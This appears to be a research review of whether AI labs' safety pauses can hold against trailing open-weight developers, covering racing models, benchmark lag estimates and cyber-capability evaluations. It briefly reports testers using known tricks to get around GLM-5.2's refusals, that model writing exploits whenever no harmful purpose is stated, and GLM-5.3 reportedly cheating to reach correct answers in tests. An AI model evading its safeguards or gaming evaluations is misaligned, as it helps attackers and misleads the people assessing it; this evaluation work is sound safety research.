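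Adding a team to the model is different from adding a follower, which is behind by definition, because each new team draws its skill from the same range as the others and may well turn out to be the best. The version with public information is more useful here, because outsiders can see roughly who leads from released models. In that version, the winner's level of precaution equals its margin over the second-best team divided by e, so a distant third team has no effect on it.

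A follower several months behind does little harm while two leaders are nearly level, because the leaders are already pressing each other to take fewer precautions. Once the leaders have agreed to be careful, the pressure comes mainly from the best developer outside the agreement. If enmity is 1 and the leader's margin over that developer is 0.5, the leader takes precautions of 0.5. If the margin shrinks to 0.25, so do the precautions. A leader that uses up its lead on a pause may therefore find it harder to keep its promises on safeguards afterwards.

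In Gan's model, where labs choose how fast to go, more competitors also mean more danger. The labs share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. With three equal labs, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the combined risk of catastrophe is 75%. With two labs, the figures are 11% and 53%. With four, each lab goes as fast as the model allows and the risk is 81%. Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these numbers show the direction of the effect but are little guide to its real size.

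Binding one lab out of three reduces the risk much less than binding all three. A common rule that set the best pace for the three labs together would reduce the risk to 6%. If one lab adopts that pace alone, the other two cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, a little over a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early.

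All three labs are leaders, so the result mainly shows what happens when an agreement leaves out a leader. A follower becomes comparable to the missing lab only as it catches up. This is consistent with a leaders-only commitment working for a while and then failing, though Gan did not model the period when the follower is catching up.

Gan also finds that if every lab published its research findings immediately, all of them would slow down, because no lab could get ahead or gain by hurrying. Today's open-weight followers don't create that situation, because they publish models some months behind leaders who keep their own findings secret. The leaders therefore still have a reason to race.

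### Whether the follower stops too

A leader has more reason to wait if it expects the follower to hold back after catching up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve, but more slowly than the companies can advance at full speed. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

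In one stable outcome, the leader slows to the pace of the threshold, the follower races until it draws level, and then both keep to that pace. The leader loses its lead, as in the catch-up model, but the follower then holds back too. If the follower would keep racing after it caught up, slowing down would give the leader only a temporary period of safety. In a numerical example of that case, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is about 1.5%, but a company that maximises profit would race.

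The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to develop AI faster than it can be made safe. When the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each company expects of the other. When the risk is high, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never will, because a short period of safety is worth more than the lead it gives up. This is good theoretical support for a leader's promise of restraint, even though followers will eventually undo its effect. The argument holds only if the leader believes the risk is high and cares about it, at least for the sake of its own profits.

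Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk when companies can hide their newest systems for some months. A company that breaks the understanding can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the catch-up model, by contrast, an unreleased lead made the pause last longer.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models stopping as permanent. When risk is high relative to the profit from advancing, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they learn this slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that teams are safest when they know least about how capable everyone is, but each team in their model chooses only once and so can't respond to a rival's restraint, a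 limitation that Fudenberg and Koh point out.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the more capable company creates danger. This is reasonable for the risk of losing control of the most advanced system, but it leaves out the risk that people will misuse weights published by a follower well behind the frontier.

### Restraint by a follower

All of this assumes that the first developer to hold back, if any does, is a leader. An online essay, *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, proposes that a follower go first. In its scenario, two developers are racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and whoever finishes first either gains control of the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. The essay argues that a follower bound to lose should stop and prove that it has stopped, because the leader might then feel safe enough to slow down and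 take more care. The follower would lose the race either way, but stopping makes it more likely to survive.

The essay gives four conditions for this to be the follower's best move:

- The follower cannot catch up while both continue at their present speeds.
- The leader won't slow down out of caution by enough for the follower to overtake it.
- The follower would rather live in a world the leader controls than have AI take over.
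- Coming second has no value of its own.

A follower's pause can be worthwhile even if the leader probably won't respond. If a pause by the leader would reduce the risk by ten percentage points, and the leader has a 20% chance of pausing in return, the follower's pause reduces the risk by two points on average.

The leader should then pause if it can be sure it would detect the follower resuming work, if it would stay ahead by resuming at the same time, and if no new method is likely to let the follower overtake it in the meantime. With more than two developers, every follower would have to stop.

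A leaders-only commitment fits these conditions badly. A leader's public promise to stop breaks the second condition because it gives the follower a chance of winning. To meet that condition, the follower would have to stop first, or both would have to stop together. The fourth condition also looks false for today's followers, which earn money and influence from models less capable than the leaders'. It might become true near superintelligence, if the first developer to reach it could control everything.

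In a note added to *Pause from Behind* on 24 May 2026, its author mostly disowned the argument, saying that AI may not advance smoothly enough for such a sequence of moves and that a short pause would be nowhere near long enough to make superintelligence safe. The author instead recommended *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which argues that people who fear a machine that could seize the world should consider preventing anyone from building it, as well as trying to build a safe one first.

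There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more right away, but raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. That risk was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further round.

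In the planned tests, players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. This result is fragile because, when both players had chosen safely in the previous round, the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

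The opponent's behaviour was a more reliable predictor. Players were clearly more likely to choose either safe or unsafe development if their opponent had just made the same choice. That gives leaders some reason to hope that followers will be more careful if they see leaders being careful. But an unsafe choice in the experiment endangered only the player who made it, and the players were individuals in a short game, with no investors or governments urging them to catch up.

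## Benchmark estimates of how far open models trail

How long a leaders-only commitment holds depends partly on how far behind the followers are when it begins. Several organisations have estimated this for open-weight models by comparing scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Their 2026 estimates range from about two to ten months. The models themselves differ, but much of the spread comes from which tests the analysts used and what they counted as catching up. Nearly all of the estimates compare models the public can use, so they bear more directly on misuse than on loss of control inside a laboratory.

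### Putting models on one scale

To compute a lag, an analyst gives every model a single score and then looks up when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Scoring is the harder step because few models have been run on all the same benchmarks, and some benchmarks are much harder than others. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations, to evaluate the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

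In this method, each model i has a capability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j. The chance that the model succeeds is p = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The method finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, so success on hard tasks raises a model's estimated capability even if it was never tested on the easy ones.

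On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method's main weakness is that it reduces each model to one number. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at programming can get the same score as one that is fair at both.

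Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 is an example of how the second step works. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI released in August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. Kimi's lag was therefore five months, the time since a closed model had passed its score.

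### Gaps in time and gaps in score

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026, it estimated that the average gap since January was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

For the May figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model scored higher than an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

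This rule is generous, because an open model that loses to a closed one in nine recalculations out of ten still counts as level with it. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The rule makes a large difference for Kimi K2.6. The interval around its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might have been as good as the best closed model of December 2025, which scored 154.2. If so, its lag would be counted from the next closed record, in February 2026, and would be two and a half months instead of five.

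The generous rule suits someone who worries that a follower may already have a dangerous capability, while the stricter one is better for estimating when the follower probably has it.

Epoch calculated the gap in score by subtracting the best open score from the best overall score on each day and averaging the differences. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the 8-point gap suggests a lag longer than four months. The generous matching rule explains part of the mismatch, because it shortens the lag but doesn't affect the gap in score.

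The rise from 7 points to 8 is also weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in, which can change older models' scores. OpenAI's o3 went from about 144 points in the October data to 147 in the May data, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

Small differences in raw percentages can be especially misleading. Mozilla announced in July 2026 that the performance gap between open models and the best closed ones had "narrowed to just 3%". A September update put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on another index, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The same update used METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The figures are compatible, because three points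 can take months to gain when the best models are already near the top of a test. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Raschka's figure of about three months for the strongest open model in December 2026 comes from another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparing models over long periods. For each open model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

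By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed. A lag measured this way falls when a better open model appears, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Comparing one model's lag on launch day with another's a month after launch is therefore misleading. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December and 177 two days later. These figures show no steady trend.

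All of these estimates give the age of the closed models that open ones can match today, not how long open models will take to match today's leader. If the leaders stopped now, the time needed to catch up would matter more, and it could be quite different. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Closed models had taken about 12 weeks to get from Ergo's level, 323, to Kimi's, 337, and then gained the next 31 points in about 13 weeks. Open models would need about six months to gain those 31 points at the earlier rate, or about three months at the later one. These figures are rough because a point near the top of the index may be harder to gain than one lower down.

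Extending the trend in past lags has already produced one bad forecast. In *Prediction*, Dborin used changes in the backward lag to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that date Raschka published the lag figure of 93 days.

### One benchmark at a time

Another method measures the lag on each benchmark separately instead of using a combined index. The analyst sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5%, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months on each.

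Independent researchers applied this method to 17 benchmarks in 2026 and found about 110 usable crossings. Open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The two groups shared no tests, but in both the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and grew afterwards.

The method counts a lag only once an open model has reached a threshold that closed models crossed earlier. It excludes thresholds that only closed models have crossed, because the length of those lags is not yet known. Excluding them would bias a forecast of how long open models will take to catch up, but it does not bias a comparison of today's completed lags with those of earlier years.

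Patchy testing is a bigger problem. If nobody tested the first open model capable of crossing a threshold, the measured lag keeps growing until someone tests a later one. The researchers excluded crossings they thought were affected, relying largely on an AI model's judgement, which they sometimes overruled. Luck can also lengthen the measured lag. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored a little above its true ability, and benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score.

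### Public and private tests

CAISI's evaluations of individual models also show how much the estimated gap depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which put it about two months behind. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek may well have chosen benchmarks that favored its model. CAISI could not have selected tests for their poor results, because it committed to them before it saw the scores.

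CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of six months for a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

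The fall from eight months to six does not show that open models gained two months on the leaders, because the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 cover different tests. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro included ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek solved 46% of tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 79%. The results for GLM-5.2 do not include that test. On PortBench, the two Chinese models' scores were too close to show which was better.

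CAISI's software results compare PortBench with SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix reported problems in real programs:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

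GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. One explanation is that developers of open models train on public tests, either by accident, because the questions are in their training data, or on purpose, by adjusting a model until its score improves. Epoch AI considers deliberate adjustment plausible and warns that its own estimate may therefore understate the lag.

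The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, does as badly on PortBench as the two open models, with almost the same score on the public test. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but trails it by 17 points on PortBench. The private test seems to measure a somewhat different skill that better separates strong models from middling ones. Across the 17 benchmarks, private tests showed nearly twice the lag that public tests did. That is better evidence that public scores understate how far open models trail, because it does not depend on one kind of task.

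### Unreleased models

Epoch AI's other reason for thinking its estimate is too low is that leading laboratories do not always release their best models. Its index covers only models with enough published results. For example, its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and give it no score. Raschka likewise notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. When the concern is loss of control, that unreleased lead has to be added to the measured lag.

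Unreleased models also make it hard to tell whether restraint is working. If leading developers withheld their strongest models but kept training, public scores would show open models catching up quickly, even though the unreleased models' lead had not shrunk.

Developers behind the frontier can also have closed or unreleased models. Epoch's data include Meta's Muse Spark, which Meta offered only through its own service. It scored 155.1 in April 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 155.3. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, which came out later that month, scored 151.6. The developer closest behind the leaders may therefore be one that publishes no weights. Leaving such a company out of an agreement to stop training could shorten a pause more than leaving out the open-weight developers would.

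### When tests make open models look worse

Some errors make the lag look longer than it is. An evaluator may not know how to get an open model to perform at its best. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special prompt supplied by Z.ai, and without that prompt the scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator who used a standard prompt for every model would have found a larger gap. CAISI also gave every model the same basic software for working through longer tasks, and a model might score higher with its developer's own software.

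A model's score can also depend on who hosts it. A company that wants to keep its test questions secret may avoid a Chinese developer's servers and pay another company to run the downloaded model. A small fault in the host's set-up can then lower the score without anyone noticing. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's six-month estimate, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on machines it rented itself and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

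Launch-day scores also don't reflect improvements the public later makes to a downloaded model. Closed models improve with better tools too, but only in ways their developers allow.

For misuse, there is even less reason to assume that closed models have a comfortable lead. CAISI asked the American companies to switch off their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, so it could measure what their models could do. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, so on a task that the filters block, an open model may be more useful to a criminal than a closed model several months ahead of it.

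Developers can also make an open model look better on benchmarks by letting it work longer. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that all of the model's benchmark results came from its highest effort setting, which typically used much more text than closed models needed on similar tests. He put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. This is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, including the model's performance in ordinary use, so nobody can check it the way they can check an index. The estimate is longer than the 95 days Raschka measured for the same model, as one would expect if the benchmarks overstated its ability.

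### Uneven skills

How far a model trails the frontier can vary widely by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website, in tests by the evaluator Arena. American policymakers had until then been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing institutes, found Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier on cyber tasks.

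Some older tests can no longer measure any lag because every recent model gets nearly everything right. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, CAISI recorded scores of 98.6% for GLM-5.2, 97.1% for Opus 4.8 and 100% for GPT-5.5. An open model can appear to have caught up on such a test even if it would fail on harder problems. Newer and less familiar tests tend to show longer lags. Few developers are likely to have trained for one test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months.

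Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly writes in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models can look strong but sometimes lack closed models' ability to generalise. Anthropic competes with open models, but the private tests and the furniture results support his view. Open models also lag further on tests of hacking than on the general indices. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

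A commitment that restricts one ability should therefore use the lag for that ability. The general lag is more appropriate for a commitment to pause all training above some level, because such a pause would hold back every ability.

The general figure also doesn't account for the hardware a model needs. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which most people do not own but can rent. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A withheld capability might become available first to people who can rent several expensive chips, and some months later to anyone with a good gaming computer. The second group is far larger and harder to monitor, because cloud companies can watch for misuse on their own machines but not on home computers.

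### What a month of lag is worth

A lag in months does not show how much more the leaders' models can do. One way to estimate that difference is to use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

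If a follower is m months behind the leader on the same curve, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of 2^(m/3.6). A four-month lag gives a factor of about 2.2, so if the leader's model could handle 24-hour tasks, the follower's could handle tasks of about 11 hours. The factor would be 1.5 for a two-month lag, 3.2 for six months and 4.7 for eight months.

In METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a leader's horizon was only 1.5 times that of a follower four months behind, and a follower had to be almost eight months behind to be at the disadvantage that four months brings today. Mowshowitz says of Kimi K3 that it was fewer months behind than earlier open models but that "the months are denser now". A shorter lag can therefore mean a larger gap in capability. If the leaders stopped during a period of fast progress, followers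 would need longer to catch up than the lag in months suggests, unless they had sped up as much as the leaders.

The conversion is only illustrative. It assumes that open and closed models follow the same curve, and METR's figures for individual models are uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that, even with an improved set of tasks, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. That gap is about as large as the difference implied by a four-month lag. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and it found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

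Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If benchmarks overstate the horizons of open and closed models equally, the ratio between them is unaffected. But Naam also found that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. With slower growth, a four-month lag would correspond to a difference in horizon of less than a factor of 2.2. If benchmarks overstate open models more than closed ones, the true difference would be larger.

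### The range of estimates

| Estimate | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Capabilities index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Item response theory, public and private tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Threshold crossings | 2026 | First closed and open models to reach each score on 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private |
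| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Item response theory, public and private tests | 6 months |
| Mowshowitz, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Personal judgement | At least 4 months, median guess 6 |
| Mozilla's estimate | September 2026 | Fit to METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | One test of visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November–December 2026 | Look-back on a progress index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
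| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Look-back on a progress index | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

The estimates suggest that open models trail the best public models in general capability by about three to eight months, most likely four to six. A single release can briefly cut the lag to about two months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did at 64 days. People preparing defences against misuse should plan for the short end of the range, because one open-weight release can end the adaptation buffer.

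## Tests of cyber and biological capability in trailing models

A government that fears attacks on hospitals or an engineered pandemic needs to know when open models will be able to break into computer networks or help someone make a virus. It cannot work out either date from an overall lag of four to six months.

A model can trail the frontier by more or less in hacking than in general capability, partly because developers choose what to train for. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind in general but only four months behind in hacking, where it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than would be expected from its general scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese labs have been fine-tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks.

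Hacking involves several skills. In Z.ai's own tests, its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It was far worse at exploiting flaws, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe a timed test in which GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

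The same distinction probably explains a disagreement about GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it on par with leading American models. A few weeks later, official testers judged it to be months behind. The companies had tested investigation and finding flaws, while the official tests gave more weight to carrying out attacks.

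### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most detailed measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and looked for older closed models that had done equally well.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 for someone with one to three years' security experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of words that models read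 and write).

GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of task difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hacking models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part used simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model normally had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

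On this network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

AISI concluded that recent open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer range describes GLM-5.2, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. Basing the range on the stronger model is reasonable when the concern is misuse, because an attacker can download whichever open model is best. But the two ranges overlap and the study included only two recent models, so it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing will last.

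The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can afford one such attempt with Opus 4.5 could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra attempts can make up for unreliability, though they don't help with a step the model can never complete. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

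AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

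The most important limit of AISI's estimate is that, as AISI warned, it does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Those jumps were among the largest AISI had ever seen. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's hardest tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts according to *Frontier AI Models Achieve Dangerous Cyber-Offense Capabilities at Accelerating Pace* (2026), and GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten. GLM-5.2 had taken four months to match February's models, but it remained unclear whether trailing models would match the much stronger April models as quickly.

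### What GLM-5.2 would refuse

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, also from July 2026, found that the model still trailed GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in cyber capability. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On a separate set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%.

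CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without stating a harmful purpose. The second result is more relevant to misuse, because criminals don't have to state their purpose either. Both results also make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because CAISI only tried to get around the refusals and did not remove them from the model.

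SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models that had their safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The weaker open model was therefore probably more useful to an ordinary customer who wanted to carry out a cyberattack.

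### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview provides a direct test of the predicted lag. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. If the lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to April's jumps in capability, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November.

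In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, released in July, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest American models did so on an average of 20.

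The security company Irregular reported similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models over long attacks but had no verified success on the company's hardest set of problems.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and held back the weights for about two weeks of security checks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, also found a large improvement when it ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. It published its results on 30 October (reported in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The table converts all scores to percentages.

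| Model | Who tested it | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | CAISI | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | UK AISI / CAISI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | CAISI | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Z.ai | 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57% |
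| GLM-5.3 (open) | CAISI, best of three attempts | about 61% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Z.ai | 78% |

GLM-5.3, an open model, roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The comparison is imperfect because the testers used different settings, and CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 counts the best of three attempts at each task. GLM-5.3 also seems less able to finish an attack than its average suggests. In the Japanese test, which allowed one attempt per task, it ran code of its choice on seven of the 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the strongest American models in July.

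GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader tests. Epoch AI has a separate version of its capabilities index for hacking, and Barry used it in October to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from the model's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from October gives March or April, so the estimate is consistent with GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview only if the lag is counted from October.

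Irregular's results also suggest a longer lag. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Among closed models, Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

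GLM-5.3 appears to have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, an important hacking skill, within the predicted time, but nobody has shown that it is equal in hacking as a whole. The date it matched that skill matters more to people preparing defences, because a criminal who can write exploits doesn't need a model that can also run the rest of the attack. The longer lag in overall hacking ability is a better guide to when trailing developers would overtake leaders that commit to pause training.

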